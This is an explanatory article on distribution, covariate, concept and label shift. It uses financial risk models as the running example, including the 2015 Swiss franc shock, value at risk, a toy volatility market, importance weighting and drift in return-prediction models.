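# Distribution shift and covariate shift: why models trained on calm markets fail in crises

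## What can change between training data and later use

A statistical model learns a pattern from past data, and its forecasts can be trusted only as far as later data follow the same pattern. Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on follow different probabilities from the data it was trained on. It occurs in spam filters, medical tests and self-driving cars. It is unusually easy to see in financial risk models, because their daily forecasts can be checked against the next day's market and because markets move suddenly from long quiet periods into crises.

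From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs. The exchange rate moved very little from day to day, so methods that estimate risk from recent price changes gave low estimates, which proved right month after month. On 15 January 2015, the bank announced that it would stop intervening, and the franc rose 16% that day. In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, Danielsson (2015) fitted standard forecasting methods to a 1,000-day window of exchange rates and calculated the probability of such a move under each. Two methods gave probabilities too small to compute. Student-t GARCH, which forecasts each day's variance from the latest squared price change and the previous variance, with extra allowance for extreme moves, produced an estimate of once in 2.1 million years. The only somewhat plausible estimate, once a century, came from extreme value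 theory, which is designed for rare events.

Danielsson attributes this to the methods' reliance mainly on observed prices. While a central bank holds an exchange rate still, prices barely change, so the methods measure little risk and don't account for the chance that the bank will give up. After the franc jumped, they greatly overstated its risk because the jump was now in their data, even though the gap between the capped rate and the market's valuation that had caused it no longer existed.

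### Splitting the joint distribution

It takes a little notation to ask whether the market's behaviour had changed or only the conditions in which the methods had to work. Write x for a model's inputs, meaning whatever it has to go on at the time of the forecast, and y for the outcome. For a lender, x might be an applicant's debts and y whether the applicant later defaults. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it always splits into two factors:

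P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each input is. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, describes how outcomes vary among cases with the same input. A forecasting model tries to estimate P(y|x), or some feature of it such as the average. Much of the theory has assumed that x determines y exactly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that assumption because hidden causes and wrongly recorded outcomes are common in practice. The assumption is also wrong for finance, where two loan applicants with identical debts can have very different outcomes.

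Distribution shift means that P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, differs between training and use. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gives the same definition under the name "dataset shift". Covariate shift means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same; a covariate is an input. Concept shift, which some authors call posterior drift or Y|X-shift, means that P(y|x) changes. Label shift means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each outcome keep their old distribution.

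These cases can look alike. Suppose that 90% of a lender's past applicants had low debts and defaulted 1% of the time, while 10% had high debts and defaulted 5% of the time. The joint probability of high debt and default is 0.10 × 0.05, or 5 in 1,000, and the overall default rate is 1.4%. If the overall rate then rises to 3.0%, any of the kinds of shift could be the cause.

| | Applicants with high debt | Default rate, low debt | Default rate, high debt | Overall default rate | Defaulters with high debt |
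|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% | 36% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 1% | 5% | 3.0% | 83% |
| Concept shift | 10% | 2% | 12% | 3.0% | 40% |
| Label shift | 10.4% | 2.2% | 10.3% | 3.0% | 36% |

After the covariate shift, the lender's old estimates of 1% and 5% are still correct for every applicant. Losses have more than doubled, but the old model will forecast the 3.0% exactly if the lender feeds it the new mix of applicants. After the concept shift, the same people apply and the old model still forecasts 1.4%, less than half the actual figure. Real lenders can face both kinds of shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example of concept shift.

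The definition of label shift doesn't mention P(y|x), yet both default rates in that row have changed. By Bayes' rule, if defaulters become more common but look the same as before, an applicant who looks like a defaulter is more likely to be one. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) likewise notes that a change in how common the classes are generally changes P(y|x) too, even when the meaning of the classes stays the same. By the definitions above, most label shifts are therefore also concept shifts, of a special and fairly tractable form. The exception is when the input identifies the outcome with certainty. P(y|x) then stays at 0 or 1 however common the outcome becomes, so the same change can be both a covariate shift and a label shift.

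Label shift is the natural assumption when y causes x. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with medical diagnosis. Diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak changes how many patients have the disease but not the symptoms it causes. Covariate shift is the more natural starting point when x causes y.

The same chapter explains why the narrower definitions all hold something fixed. If every animal formerly labelled a cat were now labelled a dog, and the reverse, while the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the new pictures alone. A classifier that had learned the old labels perfectly would be wrong every time. If the joint distribution may change in any way, past data are no guide, so every method for coping with shift has to assume that some part of the old distribution stays the same.

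### Names that clash

Researchers define these terms differently. In the literature on data streams, where records arrive continuously and models update as they go, "concept drift" often means any change in the data. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term this way, defining it as a change in P(x, y) over time, which is the same as distribution shift. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for detecting drift, reserves the term for changes in P(y|x), whether or not P(x) also changes. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) is stricter and requires P(y|x) to change while P(x) stays the same.

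The meaning of "covariate shift" has also broadened. Mahsereci, in *Dataset Shifts*, complains that machine-learning papers often use it for any shift at all, without checking whether P(y|x) changed. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for every change in P(x) and adds the word "pure" when P(y|x) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition of covariate shift in which P(y|x) changes, although the term usually means that P(y|x) stays the same. González and colleagues list at least seven other names for label shift, including prior probability shift and target shift.

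These differences in terminology matter because a correction that works when P(y|x) stays the same can fail badly when P(y|x) changes. A paper's claim to handle "covariate shift" is therefore of little use until the reader knows which factor the paper holds fixed.

Definitions of concept shift differ on whether P(x) can also change, which matters particularly for markets. Moreno-Torres and colleagues limit the term to cases where P(x) is unchanged, and put cases where P(x) and P(y|x) change together in a separate category. They describe the combined cases as rarer, and so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. That may be fair for many classification tasks. In a financial crisis, however, the inputs could reach unfamiliar values in the same week that their old relationship to the outcome breaks down, so the broader definition, which allows P(x) to change, fits better.

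### Returns, volatility and value at risk

Risk models use returns rather than prices. A day's return is the price change as a fraction of the previous price, and analysts usually compute it as the natural logarithm of the ratio of today's price to yesterday's. A fall from 100 to 98 gives a log return of −2.02%, close to the percentage change of −2%.

Volatility is the typical size of returns, usually measured by their standard deviation. Four days with returns of +0.5%, −0.5%, +1% and −1% have a mean of zero and a volatility of 0.79%. If every return were four times as large, volatility would be 3.16%. Gains and losses count equally. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, so recent volatility helps forecast how far prices may move tomorrow.

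A regime is a period, usually of calm or crisis, in which a market's prices come from one stable data-generating process. Bank regulators also use the term. According to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020), US supervisors consider whether a "regime shift" has occurred when deciding whether to adjust a bank's capital requirement. Their examples include abnormal moves in interest rates, major political events and natural disasters. The Swiss regime change has a known date because it was announced, but traders more often have to infer the regime from prices.

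The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme end, which for a risk manager means the largest losses. Value at risk, or VaR, marks where that tail begins. A one-day 99% VaR of €23 on a portfolio worth €1,000 means that the model gives a 1% probability of losing more than €23 by tomorrow. VaR does not measure how large that loss could be. It also depends on the model used to estimate it. When Danielsson compared VaR forecasts for the day of the franc announcement, the highest was 8.8 times the lowest.

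A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast is called an exception, or breach. If a 99% VaR is right, exceptions should fall on about one day in a hundred, or 2.5 times in a trading year of 250 days. US banks must count their exceptions by comparing each of the latest 250 days' results with that day's forecast, a procedure called backtesting (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*). The comparison leaves out any trades made after the forecast, so a trader's quick reactions cannot hide a poor forecast. Up to four exceptions carry no penalty. From the fifth, the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement rises in steps from 3, reaching 4 at ten exceptions. Too few exceptions can also be a sign of a poor model, because its VaR may be needlessly high. US banks' exceptions more than doubled in the volatile third quarter of 2026,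 Buttle (2026) reported in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*.

### A toy market

Real markets change in several ways at once, but in a toy market each part can change separately. In the one used here, the input x is recent volatility, in per cent per day, and the outcome y is the next day's return, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation x. A risk model's 99% VaR is 2.326x.

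The multiplier is 2.326 because a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below −2.326 with probability 1%. Dividing y by x produces such a variable, so y falls below −2.326x with probability 1%. On a calm day with x at 1%, the VaR is 2.326% of the portfolio, or €23.26 on €1,000. On a crisis day with x at 4%, it is 9.304%, or €93.04. As long as this relationship between x and y holds, exceptions occur on 1% of days at every level of x.

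Covariate shift changes how often each value of x occurs. Suppose the training data contain 95% calm days with x at 1% and 5% crisis days with x at 4%, and the market then moves to an even split. The distribution of the next return given x stays the same, but the variance of returns overall, which is the average of x², rises from 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 8.5. Their standard deviation rises from 1.3% to 2.9%. An analyst who looked only at the returns might conclude that the relationship between x and the next return had changed, when only the mix of days had.

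Concept shift changes the rule that connects x to y. For example, the standard deviation of the next return might become 1.5 times x. On a day when x is 1%, the correct VaR would then be 3.489%, but the model would still give 2.326%. The return distribution could also stop being normal and put more probability on extreme losses, even with the same standard deviation. In either case, x can keep taking its usual values.

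Label shift would make large returns more common while leaving the distribution of x among days with any given return as it was. It fits the toy market poorly, because tomorrow's return cannot cause the volatility that came before it. The algebra still shows what it would do:

new P(y|x) = old P(y|x) × [new P(y) / old P(y)] × [old P(x) / new P(x)]

The last bracket does not depend on y, so it only rescales the curve. The middle bracket is greater than 1 for the large returns that have become more common, so it moves probability away from the centre. The risk model would then face a concept shift, because on a day with x at 1% the next return would have a standard deviation above 1%, and a VaR of 2.326% would be too low.

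The kind of shift a crisis brings depends partly on the model's inputs, as the franc shows. On the morning of 15 January 2015, recent volatility was low, as it had been for months, so a model with that one input would have received a familiar value. The return that followed was far larger than x would have suggested, which points to a change in P(y|x). Yet Danielsson also argues that anyone who took account of the increasingly costly interventions would have thought an end to the cap somewhat likely. If x included the cost of intervention, the same day might count as covariate shift, because that input would have had an unfamiliar value while the relationship between overstretched pegs and returns stayed the same.

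## When only the inputs change

Covariate shift does not always harm a model. Suppose that recent volatility, x, in the toy market rises from 1% a day to 3%, while the next day's return still has a standard deviation of x. The risk model raises its VaR from 2.326% of the portfolio to 6.978%, and losses exceed it on 1% of days, as before. A model that leaves x out and always assumes a volatility of 1% keeps its VaR at 2.326%. A loss of that size is now only 0.775 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal variable falls below that point 22% of the time. For this model, the rise in volatility amounts to a concept shift, and losses exceed its VaR on about 55 days in a trading year instead of 2.5.

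### Why a correct model keeps working

A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose an analyst knows that the standard deviation of the next return is some multiple b of x, but has to estimate b from data. The true value is 1. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the value of b that makes the observed returns most probable. This is the same as minimising the average log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to each return. At a given x, the expected log loss is

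log b + 1/(2b²) + log x + a constant

The input appears only in log x, which doesn't depend on b. The rest is smallest at b = 1, whether x is 1% or 4%, so the average over any mix of days is smallest there too. An analyst who used only calm days would therefore find the right value for a crisis. Tian (2024) gives the general version in *Lecture 3*. At every x, the expected log loss of the wrong parameters exceeds that of the true ones by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative.

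In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved that, given enough training data, no other method can beat ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor when the model is correct. They also worked out how the shift affects the error. In a linear regression with one input that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, but mean α and standard deviation σ in use, the extra error from having to estimate the slope is proportional to (α² + σ²)/n, where n is the number of training examples. This factor is 1/n without a shift. It rises to 10/n if the input's mean moves up by three standard deviations and its spread stays the same, so the analyst needs ten times as much data for the same accuracy. A small error in the slope has little effect on predictions near the middle of the training data, but the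 effect grows with distance from it.

Researchers disagree about how often real models are correctly specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they come close to being correctly specified. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of a book on covariate shift, argues that models in practice are always wrong to some extent, because nobody knows enough beforehand to choose the right form. The second view seems safer for markets, because there is no known formula for returns and ten years of daily data contain only about 2,500 observations.

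### A good fit in the wrong place

In the toy market, the expected value of tomorrow's squared return is x². Suppose an analyst instead fits a straight line to squared returns from thousands of calm days, with x spread evenly between 0.8% and 1.2%. The best line is 2x − 0.987. It is never off by more than 0.027 within that range, so an analyst who sees only calm days has little reason to doubt it. On a day when x is 4%, the line gives a variance of 7.0, but the true variance is 16. The VaR is then 6.2% instead of 9.3%, and losses exceed it on 6% of such days.

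More calm days would not help, because the line is already the best fit for calm days. An analyst with only crisis days, spread evenly between 3% and 5%, would fit the line 8x − 15.7. That line is close to the truth in a crisis but gives an impossible variance of −7.7 when x is 1%. Forecasters have to guard against negative variances with real data too. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, replaced any negative forecast with the lowest variance in the training data.

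The theory goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) explain in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that maximum likelihood finds the model closest to the truth for the training inputs. If the model's form is wrong, the closest model for the inputs met in use can be very different. They proved a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a method flexible enough to fit curves. Flexible models tend to be less affected by the shift because they can get nearer to the truth everywhere, but a smooth model still can't match a relationship with a sudden jump.

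Misspecification is one way a model can fail while P(y|x) stays the same. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, points to another: reliance on incidental features, which correlate with the outcome in the training data but aren't reliably connected to it. For example, a default model might rely on a borrower's postcode if postcode and debt were correlated in calm years. When they are no longer correlated, the model fails, although the true relationship between all the inputs and default has not changed.

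### Beyond the edge of the data

When the new inputs lie outside the old range, there are no data to guide the forecast, so it depends on the form of the model. A linear model extends the same line indefinitely. A decision tree uses yes-or-no tests on the inputs (splits) to sort the training examples into groups (leaves), and its forecast is the average outcome in the leaf. The forecast therefore stays the same however far an input moves past the last split.

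Christensen and colleagues illustrate this with a small tree that forecasts the annualized volatility of Apple's share price. If yesterday's volatility was above 26.10% and the past week's was above 27.77%, the tree forecasts 45.63%, whether yesterday's volatility was 40% or 140%.

A neural network's forecast outside its training range depends on its activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input. Christensen and colleagues used one that leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. A network built from this function produces a forecast made of straight segments, so beyond the last bend it is a linear model. The slope there depends partly on the last stretch of training data and partly on chance, because training starts from random weights. Two networks that agree on calm days can therefore disagree in a crisis. Christensen and colleagues trained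 each network 100 times and averaged the best ten to reduce the effect of the random start. With an activation function that levels off, such as tanh, the forecast eventually goes flat, as a tree's does.

The table gives forecasts for the toy market on a day when x is 4%, from models fitted to unlimited data with x between 0.8% and 1.2%. The tree's top leaf covers all days with x above 1.1%. The network matches the true curve exactly up to 1.2%, then continues in a straight line at the slope it has there.

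| Model | Forecast variance | 99% VaR | Actual share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 16 | 9.3% | 1% |
| Neural network | 8.2 | 6.6% | 5% |
| Straight line | 7.0 | 6.2% | 6% |
| Decision tree | 1.3 | 2.7% | 25% |

All three wrong models are too low here because the true curve bends upwards. If the curve flattened out instead, the line and the network would overshoot, and the tree might be nearly right.

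A random forest averages many trees, so like a single tree it can't forecast above the highest value in its training data. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, say the same of boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers compared forecasting methods on the UK economy, where several series moved far outside their usual range during the pandemic. Forests with a small linear model in each leaf did better on hours worked because they could forecast unprecedented values. These forests also avoided forecasting collapses in employment and house prices that didn't happen. The researchers add that a limit on forecasts can be useful, since it rules out absurd ones. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) avoids the limit by using trees to set the parameters of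 a conventional forecasting model, whose output can go beyond the training range.

Flat forecasts did well in an experiment by Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*. They trained classifiers on 20,000 simulated points, then moved or stretched the inputs while keeping P(y|x) fixed. With two inputs, random forests held up best, losing between 0.1% and 2.08% of their performance. The design may partly explain this, since the true probabilities stopped depending on the first input once it was positive, and some tests moved the data in that direction, where a flat forecast is correct. With four inputs and more complicated relationships, the losses exceeded 25% in most cases.

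A clear financial example comes from March 2020. *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting* (Appiah, Trindade and Rachev, 2026) compares linear regression and boosted trees that forecast variance over the next five trading days from the same 18 inputs, built from past price ranges, returns and trading volume. After the close on 12 March, boosted trees trained on the latest four years forecast an annualized volatility of 24% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Linear regression trained on the same years forecast 224%. The actual figure was 87%. The highest five-day volatility in those four years was about 37%, so no average of outcomes in the training data could have come close.

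Both methods did better when their history went back to 2004, which included the 2008 crisis. The trees then forecast 55% and the linear model 122%. This date is an extreme case, because the researchers picked it afterwards for how much the methods differed on it. Linear models don't always overshoot. For a fund linked to oil futures, all four forecasts made that day were far too low. Over the whole period from 2020 to 2026, the linear model was more accurate on the researchers' main measure, which penalises errors relative to the size of the forecast. The trees were more accurate on squared error, but the difference was not statistically significant and almost all of it came from the oil fund.

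### Making rare days count for more

If the training data contain a few crisis days, an analyst can make them count for more. Call the training distribution P, with input probabilities p(x), and the distribution in use Q, with input probabilities q(x). The analyst wants a model with a low expected loss under Q but has outcomes only from P. Here "loss" means a measure of forecast error, such as squared error or log loss. Summing over all combinations of x and y,

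E_Q[loss] = Σ q(x) P(y|x) loss(x, y)

= Σ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] P(y|x) loss(x, y)

= E_P[w(x) loss], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The first line can use the old P(y|x) because covariate shift leaves it unchanged. The second multiplies and divides by p(x). The average loss in use therefore equals a weighted average of the training loss, with each example weighted by how many times more common its input is in use than in training. This method is called importance weighting. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that, for any fixed model, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. Minimising it therefore leads to the best model for the new inputs as the data grow.

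Suppose that 1,000 training days consist of 990 calm days with x at 1% and 10 stressed days with x at 4%, and that the analyst expects half of future days to be stressed. Each calm day gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and each stressed day a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50. A crude model that assumes the same volatility every day, fitted without weights, has a variance of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 16 = 1.15, and exceptions occur on almost 14% of days in the new mix. With weights, its variance is 8.5, and exceptions fall to a little over 2%. The model is still wrong every day, because weighting finds the best model of the chosen form but can't improve the form. Its VaR of 6.8% is nearly three times too high when the market is calm and too low when it is stressed.

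In practice the analyst has to estimate the weights too. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a method in which the analyst mixes equal numbers of old and new inputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input a 90% chance of being new, its weight is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The method needs inputs from the new period but not outcomes, which helps a lender who won't know for months or years which new applicants default. It helps a risk manager less on the first day of a crisis, when there are hardly any new inputs to learn from.

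### The price of large weights

In the example, the ten stressed days carry half of the total weight. If one of them had a return of −12% instead of −4%, its squared return would be 144 instead of 16, and the weighted variance estimate would rise from 8.5 to 14.9. The unweighted estimate would rise only from 1.15 to 1.28.

The effective sample size quantifies this. An equally weighted average of n independent observations, each with variance s², has variance s²/n. With unequal weights the variance is s² Σw² / (Σw)², so the weighted average is about as precise as an equally weighted average of (Σw)² / Σw² observations. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 25,250, so the analyst's 1,000 days of data give the precision of about 1,000,000 / 25,250, or 40, equally weighted days. Real stressed days tend to come from one or two episodes and resemble each other, so the true figure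 would probably be lower.

*Stratified Learning* (2021) likewise concludes from earlier studies that weighting can remove bias but may greatly increase variance, and that large weights make predictions unreliable. The usual response is to shrink the weights. *Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests capping them, and Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that a well-chosen cap can make a model improve faster as data accumulate. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's approach, which raises each weight to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting).

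| Weights | Calm day | Stressed day | Stressed days' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| Power of 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.07 | 9% | 599 |
| Capped at 10 | 0.505 | 10 | 17% | 287 |
| Full | 0.505 | 50 | 50% | 40 |

The middle rows are compromises. Capping the weights at 10 keeps the precision of 287 days but fits the model to a market that is stressed 17% of the time, when the analyst expects 50%. To choose between the rows, the analyst can compare their errors on held-back data. Ordinary cross-validation, which does this repeatedly with different parts of the data, gives a biased answer under covariate shift because most of the held-back days are calm. The survey's remedy is to weight those errors too, which brings back some of the instability.

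If the model is correct, weighting wastes data. In the earlier model with standard deviation bx, every day is equally informative about b, since y/x has the same distribution on calm and stressed days. With 1,000 days, the standard error of b is about 2% unweighted and about 11% with full weights, and the unweighted estimate has no bias for the weights to remove. Shimodaira showed that in large samples, full weights are best for a misspecified model and equal weights for a correct one. With moderate amounts of data, the best choice lies somewhere between.

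Gogolashvili and colleagues report an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep neural network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the classes. This is probably because a network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade errors on calm days against errors on stressed ones, so weighting those errors matters little. Researchers still disagree about whether large neural networks need weighting.

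### Missing support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that occur with positive probability. The derivation divides by p(x), so it fails for any input in the support of q but not of p. The weight there would be infinite, and there would be no training example to apply it to. If the toy market's training days all have x between 0.8% and 1.2%, weighting can favour the days nearest to 1.2%, but it can't add a day at 4%.

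In an example from *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, a straight line fitted to points on the left of a graph misses the new points on the right because the true relationship is curved. Weighting gives the leftmost points almost no influence, so the new line follows the curve's last visible direction and fits the new points well. This works when the new inputs lie just past the old ones and the curve keeps going the same way. For the theory in the rest of the book, the authors assume that the support of the old inputs contains that of the new ones.

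Appiah and colleagues compared the inputs of March 2020 with the training data. From 9 to 19 March there were 162 input values for SPY, 18 on each of nine trading days. Of these, 100 lay outside the range that the same input had covered in the previous four years, and no weighting of those four years could have made up for that. Only 4 lay outside the range since 2004. This check is lenient because it takes each input separately. Even if each of the 18 values is within its past range, together they can form a new combination, and this becomes more likely as the number of inputs grows.

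Training on a longer history is the obvious remedy when the training data contain no inputs like those in a crisis. When Appiah and colleagues extended the training data from four years to everything since 2004, the trees' disadvantage against linear regression shrank by 85% on the main measure. About three-quarters of that improvement came from 2020 alone, and whether the improvement is statistically significant depends on how the test accounts for the similarity of neighbouring days. Using the older data also assumes that volatility led to the same outcomes in 2008 as in 2020.

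## When the link between inputs and outcomes changes

If the same level of volatility leads to larger losses in one crisis than in another, P(y|x) has changed, and a model can fail even on inputs it has processed thousands of times. Suppose that in the toy market the standard deviation of the next return rises from x to 2x. The old model's 99% VaR is then half of what it should be, at 1.163 of the new standard deviations below the mean. A normally distributed return falls below that point 12% of the time, so losses exceed the VaR on about 31 days in a trading year instead of 2.5.

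The analyst fitted this model correctly. Its form was correct, the data were plentiful, and no other VaR would have been right for a day with x at 1%. A test on held-out days from the old period would have shown exceptions on 1% of them, because the old rule produced those days too.

For a model that forecasts averages, the cost has a simple formula. Write m_old(x) for the average outcome at input x under the old link and m_new(x) for the average under the new one. A well-trained model forecasts m_old(x), and its expected squared error in use is

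variance of y at x + [m_old(x) − m_new(x)]²

No forecaster can avoid the first term. The second is the error that concept shift adds. It is zero under covariate shift, and under concept shift it can be large for some inputs and small for others. In the earlier lending example, a lender that breaks even at a default rate of 8% was right to accept everyone before the concept shift. Afterwards it loses money on applicants with high debts, because 12% of them now default, although their applications look the same as before.

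In a GARCH model, the coefficients of the variance formula link inputs to outcomes, so a crisis that changes the coefficients causes a concept shift. Looser loan standards also cause a concept shift if they leave borrowers with the same recorded debts more likely to default.

### Why more calm data doesn't help

In the earlier model with standard deviation bx, the expected log loss was smallest at b = 1. Under the new rule, the part of the loss that depends on b is log b + 2/b², which is smallest at b = 2. Training on 100,000 old days instead of 1,000 would cut the standard error of b to a tenth, but the estimate would still be close to 1, half the correct value.

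Importance weighting fails for the same reason, since its derivation assumes that P(y|x) does not change. If the link has changed, the weighted average estimates the loss in a hypothetical market with the new inputs and the old link. Weighting would leave the estimate of b centred on 1 and, as before, only make it less precise.

A correct weight would need a second factor, the new P(y|x) divided by the old one. When x is 1%, that factor is ½ exp(3y²/8), where y is the return in per cent. It would halve the weight of a day with no price change and multiply the weight of a day with a −3% return by almost 15. But an analyst who could calculate this factor would already know the new link and would not need the weights.

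Even a few outcomes from the new period help. Twenty days under the new rule give an estimate of b near 2, with a standard error of about 0.32. If that estimate were a full standard error too low, exceptions would still occur on only 2.5% of days. Pooling those 20 days with the 1,000 old ones would give an estimate of about 1.03, and exceptions on nearly 12% of days, because the old data far outnumber the new.

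### What a change in coefficients costs

Coqueret and Laguerre (2025), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, worked out the cost of concept shift for linear regression. They assume that the outcome is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus random noise. The model sees some of the inputs, with coefficients β, and misses others, with coefficients θ. Both sets of coefficients may differ between training and use. Let c be the number of inputs in the model divided by the number of observations. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and c is below 1, the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable noise approaches

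(σ² + |θ_old|²) × c/(1 − c) + |β_new − β_old|² + |θ_new|²

in large samples. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and |v|² means the sum of the squares of the numbers in v.

The first term is estimation error, which shrinks as observations accumulate, and the last is the error from inputs the model misses. Concept shift adds the middle term, which is the squared distance between the old and new coefficients. It doesn't contain c, so no amount of old data reduces it. Suppose a model has 50 inputs, misses none, and faces noise with variance 1. With 500 observations, the estimation error is 0.111. If each coefficient then moves by 0.05, the drift term adds 50 × 0.0025 = 0.125. Ten times as much data would cut the estimation error to 0.010 but leave the drift term at 0.125. Collecting 5,000 monthly returns would take more than 400 years.

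When the model has more inputs than observations, the drift term is divided by c, the ratio of inputs to observations. Another term also appears, (1 − 1/c)|β_new|², for the part of the relationship that so few observations cannot determine. At c = 50, only 2% of the drift counts, but the model misses 98% of the signal whether or not the link changes. A changed link hurts it less mainly because it had learned little about the old one.

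An investor may care less about squared error than about profit. Coqueret and Laguerre study a timing strategy, in which the investor's position in the stock market each month is proportional to the forecast return. The profit is the position times the actual return. The position depends on the estimated coefficients and the actual return on the new ones, and when the inputs are uncorrelated, all the cross terms average out to zero. What remains is the product of the two coefficients on each input, added up over the inputs. The estimated coefficients are on average the old ones, shrunk by a factor f between 0 and 1, so

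expected profit = f × (β_old · β_new)

where the dot stands for that sum of products. It measures how well the two sets of coefficients line up. The table shows a model with two inputs and old coefficients of 0.2 and 0.1.

| New coefficients | Added squared error (fewer inputs than observations) | Expected profit, compared with no drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 (no drift) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 0.0125 | 50% |
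| 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.05 | 200% |
| 0.1 and −0.2 | 0.10 | 0% |
| −0.2 and −0.1 | 0.20 | −100% |

In the third row, the forecasts are less accurate than before, but the strategy earns twice as much because the forecasts still predict the right direction and the market now moves further in that direction. Drift always lowers the expected profit if the new coefficients are no larger overall than the old ones. When Coqueret and Laguerre simulated the strategy 100,000 times with 300 inputs and 100 observations, the average profits fell on the straight line that the formula predicts.

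Drift in the link between inputs and outcomes can also lower the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe interest rate divided by its volatility. The calculated drop is tiny when the inputs explain much of the outcome and large when they explain little. Stock returns are a case where the inputs explain little, since most published models explain less than 5% of the variation in monthly returns.

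### Do larger models forecast returns better?

Coqueret and Laguerre were responding to a well-known claim by Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), who argued in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. Their theory assumes that the true relationship between inputs and returns stays the same between training and use. Coqueret and Laguerre's formula reduces to the earlier one when the old and new coefficients are equal.

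*The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) describes an experiment that forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020 using 15 standard inputs, such as the dividend–price ratio and past returns. The researchers turned these into as many as 12,000 "random Fourier features", each the sine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. Each month, they fitted a new regression on the features using only the latest 12 months of data.

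With 12 features and 12 observations, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and those coefficients tend to be extreme. With 12,000 features, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which makes the forecasts less volatile. The extra features also let the model approximate the true relationship more closely. The timing strategy's annual Sharpe ratio rose with the number of features, to about 0.4, and its gain over holding the market was statistically significant (t = 2.9). Kelly advises using as many features as one can compute.

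"Better" here refers to the strategy's profits. Kaniel (2022), in *Discussion*, noted that the Sharpe ratio stays positive even where the forecasts have a much larger squared error than a naive forecast. A forecast ten times too large can have a large squared error but still earn money if its sign is right. Lazarus (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, a discussion of the study of the same title, listed possible reasons why simple models had done so badly before: returns might be unpredictable, they might depend on very many things, or the relationship might change over time. Large models address the second possibility, but the theory behind them doesn't cover a relationship that changes over time.

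Coqueret and Laguerre repeated the experiment with 600 features and 12 months of data, and split the results into 15-year periods. With the original settings, the strategy earned an average of 7.24% a month from 2005 to 2019 but 0.52% from 1975 to 1989. The results also depend on the bandwidth, a setting that controls how sharply the features bend. An analyst looking back over the previous 15 years at the end of 1974 would probably have chosen a bandwidth that had earned 5% a month, and would then have earned less than 1% a month for the next 15 years.

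| Period | Linear model with the 15 inputs | Large model, bandwidth that did best in the previous period | Large model, best bandwidth in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–1944 | 19.2% | 5.1% | 25.2% |
| 1945–1959 | 5.0% | 23.5% | 28.9% |
| 1960–1974 | −15.4% | −6.8% | 6.7% |
| 1975–1989 | −49.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1990–2004 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| 2005–2019 | 21.0% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Full sample | −5.9% | 6.5% | 13.1% |

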